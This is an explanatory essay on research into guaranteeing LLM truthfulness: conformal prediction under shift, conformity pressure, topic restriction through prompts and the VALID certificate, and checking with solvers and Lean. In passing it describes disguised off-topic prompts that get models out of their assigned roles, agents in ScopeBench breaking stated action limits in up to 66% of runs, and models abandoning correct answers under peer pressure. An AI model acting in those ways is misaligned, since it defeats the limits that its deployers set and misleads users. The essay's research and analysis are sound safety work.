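*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) tested what happens when later answers differ from the labelled examples. The systems received a reference text with each question, and the paper assumed that this text contained everything needed for the answer. The tests covered biographies, mathematics problems and search questions.

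In one experiment, researchers filtered a small model's answers with a threshold set on 50 labelled examples from GPT-4. The share of wholly correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was large in mathematics. Some scoring methods avoided this shortfall with one model, but they deleted many true claims and did worse when the researchers switched models. A developer who replaces the model therefore needs to label new examples, even if users keep asking the same questions.

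The team then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Correctness fell sharply as the share of false claims rose, and in mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%. Setting a very high target could raise correctness again, but only by deleting many more true claims. Putting the same share of false claims into the labelled examples brought correctness back to the target, but left far more answers empty. If the examples contained only 10% false claims and the test answers 25%, correctness stayed well below the target.

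Chen and colleagues made the false claims deliberately hard to spot, so the experiment shows what can happen rather than what usually does. It doesn't contradict the proof, because the altered answers were no longer exchangeable with the examples. The empty answers are a more general problem, because they count as correct by the usual convention, so a system can meet its target by deleting everything. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how often any text remained and whether it was enough to answer the question.

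The labels were uncertain. An AI model judged the claims, so "wholly correct" here means that the model found nothing wrong. On a sample of 200, the model agreed with one graduate student on 76.5% and with another on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%.

Changing how a model runs can also invalidate the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) studies mostly multiple-choice questions, for which conformal prediction has a simpler form. The model gives each option a probability, and the method keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. "Coverage" is the probability that the kept options include the right one, which is different from the share of questions that receive a definite answer. A system that keeps every option has perfect coverage but gives the user no information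 about which option is right.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models under twelve combinations of temperature and numerical precision (companies often store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory). On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, coverage was 90.2% when the threshold came from the same settings the model later ran under. With the same questions and trained models but a threshold from other settings, coverage averaged 63.9%, and 50.8% for the worst choice of settings. Using the most cautious of the twelve thresholds restored coverage in nearly every case but kept more options.

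### When others in the conversation are wrong

In dialogue, what other people or systems say can change the model's answer to the same question. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, set thresholds for four small open models answering multiple-choice questions alone. When the models then saw the same questions with messages in which several supposed peers all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%.

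Hu and Su explain this with a made-up example in which the threshold keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.42. On its own, the model gives the right option a probability of 0.55, so the method keeps it. After reading its peers' messages, the model gives the right option 0.25 and the wrong one 0.70, so only the wrong one remains, and a single remaining option looks like confidence to a user.

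Coverage for one group was again worse than the average. When Hu and Su combined the four models into one system, misleading messages reduced overall coverage from 90.1% to 75.7%. Among questions where the system had only just enough confidence in the right answer for the method to keep it, coverage fell from 87.3% to 47.4%. This group's coverage was close to the target without the messages, so the usual differences in coverage between groups under the threshold cannot explain the fall.

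With a separate threshold for each model, coverage fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B, although it still dropped to about 71% in Gemma's low-confidence group. Coverage also fell to 63% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, so size alone did not prevent the drop. When the peers were right or disagreed with one another, coverage rose above 90%.

Reweighting the examples by topic wouldn't help, because the questions hadn't changed. Setting the threshold on answers given under the same pressure restored 90% coverage, but the average number of options the combined system kept rose from 2.4 to 3.1 out of four. Developers would also have to know in advance what kind of pressure the model would face.

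These experiments used small open models, multiple-choice questions and uniformly wrong peers, so the numbers don't measure how much a guarantee for a leading chatbot would weaken in ordinary conversation. But the underlying problem applies to any dialogue, because the input to each answer includes everything said so far, and examples of single questions don't show how a model answers after a user has insisted on a mistake. Earlier experiments found that such pushback often makes models give up correct answers.

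A promise about each answer also becomes weaker over a conversation. If each answer has a 90% chance of being wholly correct and errors are independent, a conversation with ten answers has a 65% chance of containing at least one false claim. Developers could treat each conversation as a single example and promise that 90% of conversations contain no falsehood. They would then have to collect conversations with the filter running, because deleting a claim can change what users ask next.

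*From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to models that debate each other, notes that its guarantee holds for any one round fixed in advance, but not for a debate that stops whenever the result looks good enough. Similarly, a user who keeps asking until the assistant gives the answer they wanted isn't choosing an answer at random.

### How a narrower scope helps

Restricting scope makes it easier to collect labelled examples that resemble later questions. A museum can record what its visitors ask and notice when a new exhibition changes the mix. It can also check more groups separately. Separate 95% guarantees for twenty kinds of object would need at least 380 labelled answers, whereas a general assistant with 10,000 topics would need 190,000. The museum would also have fewer answers to label again after a change of model or settings.

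There is some evidence that narrow tasks are more stable. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's study, changing the settings had the least effect on the dataset in which a model turns requests to a phone into function calls. Average coverage on that dataset stayed within a few points of the target, although the worst choice of settings still missed the target for six of the eight models. The datasets differed in difficulty as well as breadth, so the task's narrowness may not be the reason for the stability.

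Narrowing the scope can also make an existing promise false, because the promise was about a particular mix of questions and may not hold for every part of that mix. If the museum restricts its assistant to coins but keeps the old threshold, the share of wholly correct answers falls from 90% to 50%. The museum then has to set a new threshold from labelled answers about coins, which will probably delete more of each answer.

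However narrow the scope, the guarantee covers only how often answers are right. The medicine assistant that errs only on questions in teaspoons fails once in 10,000 questions, so 1,000 randomly chosen examples would probably not include one. Even if they did, a single labelled answer can raise the threshold by at most one place in the ordered list, and a 90% guarantee allows about a tenth of answers to be wrong. Developers could set a separate threshold for questions in teaspoons, but only if they already suspected a problem. Until then, the assistant could meet the 90% guarantee while giving a dangerous dose to every parent who asks in teaspoons.

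## Keeping a system on its topic

A narrow topic makes a system's truthfulness easier to guarantee only if the system stays on that topic. A museum that has checked only its assistant's answers about coins has no guarantee about its answers on divorce law, which a visitor could ask about at any time.

Companies' chatbots sometimes answer questions unrelated to their intended topics. The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* reports that a user got the chatbot on clothing retailer Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The chatbot of Glean, an AI search company, recommended two to three bottles when a reporter asked how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20 people. The chatbot of AutoRabit, which helps programmers manage their code, advised first-time users of magic mushrooms to take a smaller dose.

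### Telling a model to stay on topic

The simplest way to restrict a chatbot is with a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They turned each model into 21 different assistants, including ones for bank customers, medical appointments and human resources. Each system prompt described the assistant's job, listed what it should and shouldn't answer, and gave examples of good answers and refusals.

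In each language, every assistant received 50 on-topic questions and 3,351 factual exam questions from other subjects. The exam questions came in a plain version and a disguised one, in which another model had reworded each question to sound like part of the assistant's job without changing its meaning. For example, a bank's assistant might have to help a customer whose security question is "Which planet is the largest?" The table gives the English results for seven of the models.

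| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

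Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at refusing disguised off-topic questions, but it still answered about one in 120 of them and refused one in 19 on-topic questions. Mistral also had high refusal rates on off-topic questions, but it refused more than a quarter of the on-topic ones too. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of the disguised questions but answered 92% of the plain off-topic ones, so a model can do well on the harder questions and still fail on the easier ones.

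The set of disguises was also fixed. Lei and colleagues got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a programming question outside their assigned roles by rewording it in a way that the set didn't include. A model's score therefore measures how it handles one kind of disguise, and a determined user can try others.

Answering one off-topic question made the models more likely to answer another. The researchers gave the human-resources assistant a disguised off-topic question that the model was known to answer, then asked a second off-topic question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% on plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% on disguised ones. Mistral still refused nearly all the plain questions, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%.

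Adding a line after each question that tells the model to focus on its system prompt can help. When the researchers did this, Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, and it still accepted 98.3% of on-topic questions. But the same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of on-topic questions, up from 3%, and made Mistral refuse 81% of on-topic questions in Hindi, up from a third.

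Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning at length before answering makes models easier to lead off topic, but their results are mixed. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 refused 97% of plain off-topic questions with reasoning off and 38% with it on. In the 30-billion-parameter version, refusals of disguised off-topic questions rose from 24% to 93% when reasoning was turned on.

These were 2025 models, and newer ones may follow a topic restriction more reliably, but they don't yet follow every kind of restriction reliably. *ScopeBench* (2026) put AI agents under pressure to reach a goal in 30 tasks with stated limits on what they were allowed to do. Depending on the model, the agents broke the limits in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. The limits were on actions rather than topics, but developers set both in much the same way, by telling the model.

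A developer can also put a separate filter in front of the model. In *Fence* (2026), a small model trained to spot off-topic questions for one product did better than GPT-5.2 working from a written instruction. The test used 200 real user queries, 46 of them off-topic. Even if a filter had caught all 46, the test would show with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 6% of off-topic queries from ordinary users.

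### A second model that never sees the prompt

A jailbreak works by changing how a model responds to a prompt, and it can work the same way on a filter that takes the prompt as input. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid this by using a second model whose only input is the answer. Their aim, which they call domain certification, is a proven limit on the probability that a system gives an off-topic answer, whatever the prompt.

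Their method, VALID, uses a capable general model, L, and a small model, G, trained only on text about the topic. The developers choose a strictness setting, *k*, and a maximum number of attempts, *T*. Each attempt works as follows:

1. L reads the prompt *x* and proposes an answer *y*, which is *N* tokens long.
2. VALID calculates L(y|x), the probability that L gives exactly this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that G would write the same text without having seen any prompt.
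3. If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), VALID releases the answer. Otherwise, it discards the answer and starts another attempt.

After *T* failed attempts, it abstains. A smaller *k* makes the test stricter.

The limit in step 3 grows with the length of the answer because L, which is given the question, usually assigns every token a higher probability than G does. Suppose L gives each token of an on-topic answer twice the probability that G does, and each token of an off-topic answer ten times the probability. An on-topic answer of ten tokens then has a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while an off-topic answer of three tokens has a ratio of 10³, or 1,000. A limit of, say, four per token (*k* = 2) accepts the first answer and rejects the second, which no fixed limit could do.

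Let M(y|x) be the probability that the whole system gives the answer *y* to the prompt *x*. Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The bound follows from the test in step 3. In any one attempt, L proposes *y* with probability L(y|x). If *y* fails the test, the system never releases it in reply to *x*, so M(y|x) is zero and the bound holds. If *y* passes, L(y|x) is by definition at most 2^(kN) · G(y). The chance of proposing and releasing *y* is therefore at most 2^(kN) · G(y) in each attempt, and at most *T* · 2^(kN) · G(y) over *T* attempts.

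The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can raise the limit, even if the prompt is an entire dialogue that includes earlier slips and pressure from the user. The bound also holds however badly the developers trained G, though a poor G makes the limit too high to be useful or makes the system reject good answers.

Take an off-topic answer of 20 tokens, to which G gives an average probability of 2⁻⁷, or one in 128, per token. G(y) is then 2⁻¹⁴⁰. With *k* = 3 and *T* = 1, the bound is

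2^(3 × 20) × 1 × 2⁻¹⁴⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰,

or about one in 10²⁴. Suppose an attacker finds a jailbreak that makes L give this answer half the time. L(y|x) is then 2¹³⁹ times G(y), far above the permitted 2⁶⁰, so VALID rejects the answer every time. VALID releases it only in reply to prompts for which L had at most a 2⁻⁸⁰ chance of proposing it.

This reverses what an attacker usually has to do. In an example from Emde and colleagues, telling L to repeat the answer "The cow drinks milk" makes L very likely to propose it, which makes rejection more likely. To get the sentence past the test, the attacker has to find a prompt that makes L unlikely to say it.

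The restriction does not block on-topic answers because G assigns them much higher probabilities. If G gives an answer of the same length an average probability of 2⁻² per token, the bound is 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2²⁰. No probability can exceed 1, so this bound has no effect, and VALID always releases the answer.

The bound is weakest for short answers. With the same *k* and 2⁻⁷ per token, the limit for a three-token answer is 2⁻¹², or about one in 4,000.

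### A test on medical questions

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, with Llama 3 8B as the capable model. The small model had 184 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as Llama. The researchers trained it from scratch on PubMedQA, about 200,000 questions and answers on medical research, and then on Llama's answers to such questions. For off-topic answers, they used the non-medical parts of SQuAD, a general question-answering dataset.

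With *k* set so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers, 95% of off-topic answers had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. A domain certificate depends on the worst case, which is the off-topic answer with the highest limit. Bringing that limit down to 10⁻⁵ with a single attempt meant wrongly rejecting 15% of on-topic answers.

VALID also lowered Llama's score on a standard benchmark built from PubMedQA. A question counted as correct only if Llama chose the right option and VALID would have released the written reference answer. Llama scored 73.4% without VALID, 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% with a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰. Extra attempts can recover some of the loss. At the looser settings of *k*, allowing five attempts roughly halved the false rejection rate and made the bound only five times weaker.

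Results were much worse on medical questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The score was 37.1% with a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% with a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues explain that many of these questions and answers look unlike the text that the small model was trained on. VALID therefore enforces resemblance to the training text, which isn't quite the same as being about medicine. They expect that training the small model on exam-style questions would help.

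In VALID, the small model only has to recognise the topic, which is much easier than answering well. It would rarely leave its topic if it answered the questions itself, but its answers wouldn't be good enough. In a toy task that involved sorting and altering strings of characters, a small model trained on a single task produced valid output 60% to 67% of the time, against 91% to 93% for the larger general model.

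### Limits for single answers and for all of them together

The bound applies to one exact answer, but a developer wants to know how likely the system is to give any off-topic answer. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the off-topic answers, and there are a great many of them. A paragraph with 40 places where the writer can choose between two equivalent wordings has 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², versions. If the bound for each version is 10⁻¹⁰, the bound for all of them together is about 100, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The true total may be tiny, but the certificate doesn't prove it.

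Longer answers have lower limits, but there are more of them. In the worked case, each further token divides the limit by 16, because *k* contributes a factor of 2³ and G a factor of 2⁻⁷. If there are more than 16 such off-topic ways to add each further token, the total limit rises.

Summed over every forbidden answer of *N* tokens, the bound is 2^(kN) · T times the probability that G, left to write freely, produces any forbidden answer of that length. With *N* = 20, *k* = 3 and *T* = 1, guaranteeing at most one such answer in 1,000 would require that probability to be below about 10⁻²¹. By the 3/n rule for clean tests, confirming this would take more than 10²¹ samples.

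Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the limits over all forbidden answers, so they use the highest limit instead. They can't check every forbidden answer to find that limit either, so they take the highest from a finite sample. The 10⁻⁵ certificate therefore covers only the off-topic answers in the test set, and an answer outside the set could have a higher limit. In a separate experiment with computer-science news, some repetitive strings of words had unusually high limits. The researchers judged these strings meaningless and reported the 99.99th percentile instead of the maximum, which may be reasonable but isn't a worst-case limit.

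Emde and colleagues give the example of a system that handles ten requests per second, whose developer can tolerate an off-topic response from the sample once a year. They recommend a certificate of about 10⁻⁹. At about 315 million requests a year, a given answer would then appear at most 0.3 times a year on average, even if every request were an attack. But the combined limit is about one a year for a sample of three answers, and 315 a year for a sample of 1,000. Under the 10⁻⁵ certificate from the medical test, even a single answer could appear up to about 3,000 times a year at this rate of use.

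Other methods limit the total but have other restrictions. The sampling bound from Nazeri and colleagues covers all harmful answers but applies to only one prompt, whereas VALID's bound on a single answer holds for every prompt. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a method related to conformal prediction to limit the average risk of a system that checks its answers claim by claim and rewrites the risky ones. This limit covers all kinds of answers, but only for prompts that resemble the labelled examples, and risk is measured by a guardrail model's scores. Consensus sampling limits the total for any prompt, but only if enough of its models are reliable on that prompt.

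VALID's guarantee is still useful against an attacker who wants one particular text. If a company most fears a screenshot of its chatbot producing a specific slogan, it can calculate the exact limit for that slogan, and no future jailbreak will exceed that limit. The company can also add up the limits for a few thousand listed variants, but the total doesn't cover variants that aren't on the list.

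### On-topic answers that are false

A system can stay on its topic and still state falsehoods. Emde and colleagues expect that a small model will often fail to distinguish a sentence from a similar-looking one with the opposite meaning. "Take this medicine with food" and "Never take this medicine with food" contain nearly the same words, and both belong in a medical text. If the small model, G, gives both sentences similar probabilities, VALID will usually treat them alike. Emde and colleagues describe VALID as suited to shushing a model rather than aligning it.

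VALID would not stop the medicine assistant that gives ten times the safe dose when a parent asks in teaspoons, because "Give 50 ml" is as much a medical answer as "Give 5 ml". The bound limits only answers to which G assigns low probability, and a wrong number in an ordinary sentence may be at least as likely under G as the right one.

VALID may even accept some false answers more readily than true ones. If a regulator changes the recommended dose of a medicine, or a new medicine comes onto the market, the correct answer may contain names and numbers that were not in G's training data. G will then assign a higher probability to the outdated answer.

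G also can't detect when an answer that is fine in one conversation is bad in another, because it isn't given the question. "Once a year" is a good reply to a question about how often a tax report is due, but Emde and colleagues point out that a tax assistant might give the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower. They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question, so that the reply becomes "You should shower once a year" and G can detect that it isn't about tax. This helps keep the assistant on topic but doesn't prevent false replies to questions about tax.

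An assistant that can reply "Yes" and "No" can convey information about any subject, because the question supplies the content. A user could ask a tax assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together, and G could not distinguish the answer "Yes" from a reply about tax. The researchers avoided such cases in their medical test by removing answers that weren't clearly off-topic, such as "10 million people every year", which could describe tourists or patients, and by focusing on answers of at least ten tokens. Chatbots usually write more than that, but a user can ask for a one-word reply.

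Topic control doesn't check whether answers are true, but it can support a guarantee of truthfulness that rests on other evidence. Suppose developers have good evidence that an assistant's answers about tax deadlines are true. If something prevents the assistant from answering other questions, that evidence covers everything it states. For this to be a worst-case guarantee, the topic control has to work on every input, and even one short off-topic answer is enough to break it.

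### Where a topic ends

A guarantee about a topic also requires a definite boundary between on-topic and off-topic answers. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes training models on a single specialised field, acknowledges that such boundaries are often fuzzy. The field it uses is Timoshenko beam theory, which describes how beams bend, and it is unclear where that theory ends and general structural mechanics begins. The paper leaves the formal definition of a boundary as an open problem.

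Emde and colleagues make the boundary easier to draw by dividing answers into three groups. Some are on-topic, some are off-topic and forbidden, and the rest are off-topic but harmless, so the certificate ignores them. To decide whether to forbid an off-topic answer, they suggest asking whether anyone would have a motive to obtain it, and whether it could harm users, the company or anyone else. If a medical assistant writes "The sky is blue" over and over, its answer is off-topic, but nobody gains by it. Instructions for tax fraud should be forbidden. A love poem harms nobody, but a company might forbid poems because many people would use its chatbot to write them and it would have to pay for the computing.

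These questions help a company decide what to worry about, but they don't define the topic exactly. They also work less well when the dangerous answer is close to the topic. Advice on tax fraud is clearly off-topic for a medical assistant, but for a tax assistant, a model that recognises tax by its wording would probably accept it, because it uses the same vocabulary as honest advice.

Many ordinary questions belong to several topics. Suppose a woman asks a tax assistant, "My doctor wants me to have a stairlift and my landlord won't pay. Can I deduct the cost?" Suppose also that the tax rules allow the deduction only if the equipment is medically necessary and nobody else is legally required to pay for it. The question is about tax, but the answer depends on her health and on housing law.

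The assistant could refuse, which would keep it on topic but leave a tax question unanswered. It could say yes, but that answer would rely on medical and legal judgements outside its topic. Or it could say that she can deduct the cost if the stairlift is medically necessary and nobody else is legally obliged to pay. That statement is true and concerns only tax, but it leaves her with the harder task of deciding whether both conditions are met. Her next question will probably be whether her landlord is obliged to pay.

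People would disagree about where to draw the line here, and the available tests mostly leave such cases out. Lei and colleagues had three people judge whether each question meant to be on-topic really was, and kept only those on which all three agreed. The off-topic questions were exam questions, most of them far from the assistants' jobs. The scoring is fair because every question has a clear right response, but the acceptance and refusal rates therefore describe easy cases. A real tax assistant would get many questions like the one about the stairlift.

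Developers can set an exact boundary by defining a system's scope by the format of its inputs and outputs instead of by subject. For example, a short program can check that a tax assistant accepts only the name of a form and a year, and replies only with a date. Such an assistant can't discuss other subjects, but it can still give the wrong date.

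## Restricting answers to claims a machine can check

A program can check the content of some claims as well as their format. It can redo a sum, test every step of a mathematical proof, or work out whether a refund follows from a shop's rules. A system that states only such claims can still discuss many subjects.

### Formalise, decide, report

Checking programs need exact logical statements, but people ask questions in ordinary language. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide the work of a combined system into three stages:

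1. A language model formalises the question, which means translating it into a logical formula.
2. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, decides the formula.
3. A language model reports the result in words.

Suppose a shop gives a full refund if a customer returns an unopened item within 30 days of delivery, and not otherwise. A customer ordered a kettle on 1 June and received it on 8 June. She hasn't opened it, and she asks whether she can get a full refund if she returns it on 5 July. The table shows her question at each of the three stages, with a correct formalisation and with one that counts the 30 days from the wrong date.

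| Stage | Correct formalisation | Incorrect formalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Formalise | Refund exactly when unopened and (return date − delivery date) ≤ 30 | Refund exactly when unopened and (return date − order date) ≤ 30 |
| Decide | 27 ≤ 30, so a refund is due | 34 > 30, so no refund is due |
| Report | "Yes, you can get a full refund." | "No, you are too late for a refund." |

To prove that a refund is due, the solver checks whether the rule, the facts and "no refund" can all be true together. With the correct formula they can't, so a refund is due. The incorrect formula doesn't express the shop's rule, but the solver uses it to produce an equally valid proof that no refund is due.

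If the customer hadn't mentioned whether the kettle was unopened, neither "refund" nor "no refund" would follow, and the system would have to abstain or ask her. The method also fails if the rules and facts contradict one another. No situation could make them all true, so every claim seems to follow. Developers should therefore have the solver check for contradictions before using it to test claims.

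The solver's stage has a worst-case guarantee because a sound solver is right about every formula it settles, even one influenced by a hostile user. Many solvers also produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check, so nobody has to trust the solver. As with Presburger arithmetic, a solver may run out of time, and the system then has to abstain.

Language models carry out the other two stages, and nobody has proved that they do so correctly. Huang and Deng prove that the verdict is the true answer to the user's question if the solver is sound and the formula is faithful to the question, but they have to assume the formula is faithful.

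Developers can do part of the formalising before any customer arrives, because the shop's rule is the same for everyone. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a formal version of a policy, programs that check compliance with it, and proofs that these programs check exactly what the formal version requires. A proof checker verifies the proofs, so people need to review only the formal version. During use, a model still has to extract the facts of each case from text, and the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in this step. For example, if a customer writes that her kettle "came last Monday" and the model gets the date wrong, she could get a wrong answer even if the formal rule is correct.

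Some rules also have no exact formal version. A program can check that the credit for a cancelled order went back to the original payment method, but Bhat and colleagues also mention guidelines such as "prioritize customer satisfaction", which are too vague for a program to check.

### What a checked mathematical proof guarantees

Mathematicians already write statements that are close to formal logic, and many use Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of each proof. Other programs can check the same proofs independently, as Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean*.

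Once a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem is equally well established whether the proof came from a careful mathematician or from a model that often makes things up. But the kernel establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms.

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, recommends checking four things in code written by AI: that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, that the code compiles, that the proof uses only accepted axioms, and that a second kernel also accepts the proof. Checking the axioms exposes code that assumes what it should prove. The second kernel guards against faults in the first, and Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness.

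These tests can take a lot of work. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, the owners of a small website applied the four tests to their own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, although two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean.

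No kernel can confirm that a formal statement matches a paper, because the paper's theorem is in prose. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Xena Project gives a formal version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone trying to prove the statement would soon notice this mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement.

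A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 5 is 0. Suppose someone formalises "this company never makes a loss" as "revenue minus costs is never less than zero", using natural numbers for both revenue and costs. The kernel will accept a proof of that statement for any company, even one that loses money.

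A short statement can also depend on very long definitions. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines of code. They include definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully.

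Xena Project considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This makes sense for this kind of theorem, because a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably make the list wrong and the theorem false. A proof is much weaker evidence when the theorem would still be true, but less interesting, with a wrong definition.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI announced new results by an unreleased model. The company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

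OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would reject a proof containing such an error, because the faulty step wouldn't follow from the steps before it.

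These withdrawals are weak statistical evidence that Lean code prevents errors. All three stem from a single error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had about a 55% chance of being in one without it. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that the kernel examines every step.

Checking whether the formal statements match the papers takes longer. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, the Xena Project blog reported that nobody had checked this systematically, though its author had no reason to expect failures.

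The post found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code (13%), the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, one manuscript gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. Readers of a paper that comes with Lean code therefore still have to find out which of its theorems the kernel checked.

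### Checking answers against a company's rules

Company policies are less exact than mathematics, but many answers about them follow from written rules. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks service implements a method by Bayless and colleagues, according to *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI agents in finance. A language model turns a policy document into formal rules, each with a plain-language version. A model then translates a chatbot's answer into the same logical language, and a solver tests whether it follows from the rules.

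*VERAFI* itself puts formal rules into the agent's prompt as guidance instead of using them to check the answer afterwards. This may improve the answers, but it gives no guarantee, because the agent can ignore the guidance.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless et al., 2025) reports soundness above 99% on its benchmarks, meaning that the system almost never confirmed an invalid statement. This is a measured rate, whereas strict soundness allows no exceptions. If 1,000 of the 10,000 answers given by a company's chatbot contradict its policy, and the check wrongly confirms 1% of those, customers receive ten false answers marked as verified.

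When correctness matters most, the method translates a statement several times and checks that the translations are logically equivalent. This catches many mistakes but leaves some valid answers unconfirmed. Suppose each translation is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent and spread evenly over ten wrong formulas. Three translations will all be right 72.9% of the time, and all three will agree on the same wrong formula only once in 100,000 cases. In most of the remaining 27% of cases, at least one translation is right, but the check doesn't identify which.

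Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the policy has a misleading sentence, a model may misread it the same way each time, and the three translations will agree on the wrong formula. A company can guard against this by asking people who know the policy to review the formal rules, but they can't review the translation of every answer.

### How faithful the translations are

Studies from 2026 give very different error rates for formalisation, partly because their tasks differ. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) tested models on FOLIO, a set of logical reasoning problems in English on many subjects. A small model they trained for the task produced a formula equivalent to the reference formula on its first attempt 44% of the time, and in at least one of ten attempts 55% of the time. Before this training, the figures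 were 16% and 22%.

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) reports far fewer errors in a much narrower setting. The system answers questions about numbers in a table, and releases an answer as verified only if Lean accepts a proof based on values that a separate program read from the table. Otherwise it abstains. When the system was given the formal version of each question, it answered all 120 test questions correctly. When a language model had to write the formal version, Claude Sonnet made mistakes in 3.3% of cases and Claude Opus in 1.7%. Such mistakes would not prevent Lean from accepting a proof, because Lean checks the proof only against the formal version of the question.

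These two studies used different models and standards, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scope. But the narrower system had a short, fixed vocabulary for describing tables, which gives a model fewer ways to mistranslate a claim.

Some mistakes come from ambiguity in the original wording. If the customer returns her kettle on 8 July, exactly 30 days after delivery, it is unclear whether she is still "within 30 days". One model might write "fewer than 30 days" and another "at most 30 days", and the two formulas give different results only on that date.

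Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use a solver to find such cases. They had a model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a kidney dialysis machine five times. For each pair of translations, the solver searched for a situation that one allowed and the other ruled out. In one example, translations of a permitted temperature range disagreed about whether 33°C and 40°C were allowed. Twelve of the 64 requirements had translations that weren't equivalent. After a model reworded those 12 to settle the disputed cases, each gave a single translation.

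Agreement among the translations shows that the new wording is clear to the model, but not that the engineers wanted the limits included, so Hall and Eiers have a person review the reworded requirements.

Once the requirements are formal, a solver can help a model correct its answers. Hall and Eiers asked a model 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in particular situations. At first, 55.4% of its answers followed from the formal requirements. Showing the model which requirements had been broken by an answer the solver rejected raised this to 80.0%. Adding a counterexample, a situation that met every requirement but contradicted the answer, raised it to 98.5%. The score measures agreement with the formal requirements, so an answer that follows from a mistaken requirement would still count as correct.

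Sometimes a system can be safe without settling what a rule means. The shop could promise a refund only if the kettle meets the strict reading of "within 30 days", refuse one only if it fails the generous reading, and send anyone who returns a kettle on the thirtieth day to the manager. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, developed a general version of this idea at Amazon Web Services. It works as follows:

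1. A language model writes several candidate formulas for a rule.
2. A solver arranges them from stricter to looser.
3. Starting from a strict formula that satisfies the rule, the system asks a language model whether the extra cases allowed by the next looser formula also satisfy the rule.
4. If the model accepts them, the system moves to the looser formula. If not, it stops there.

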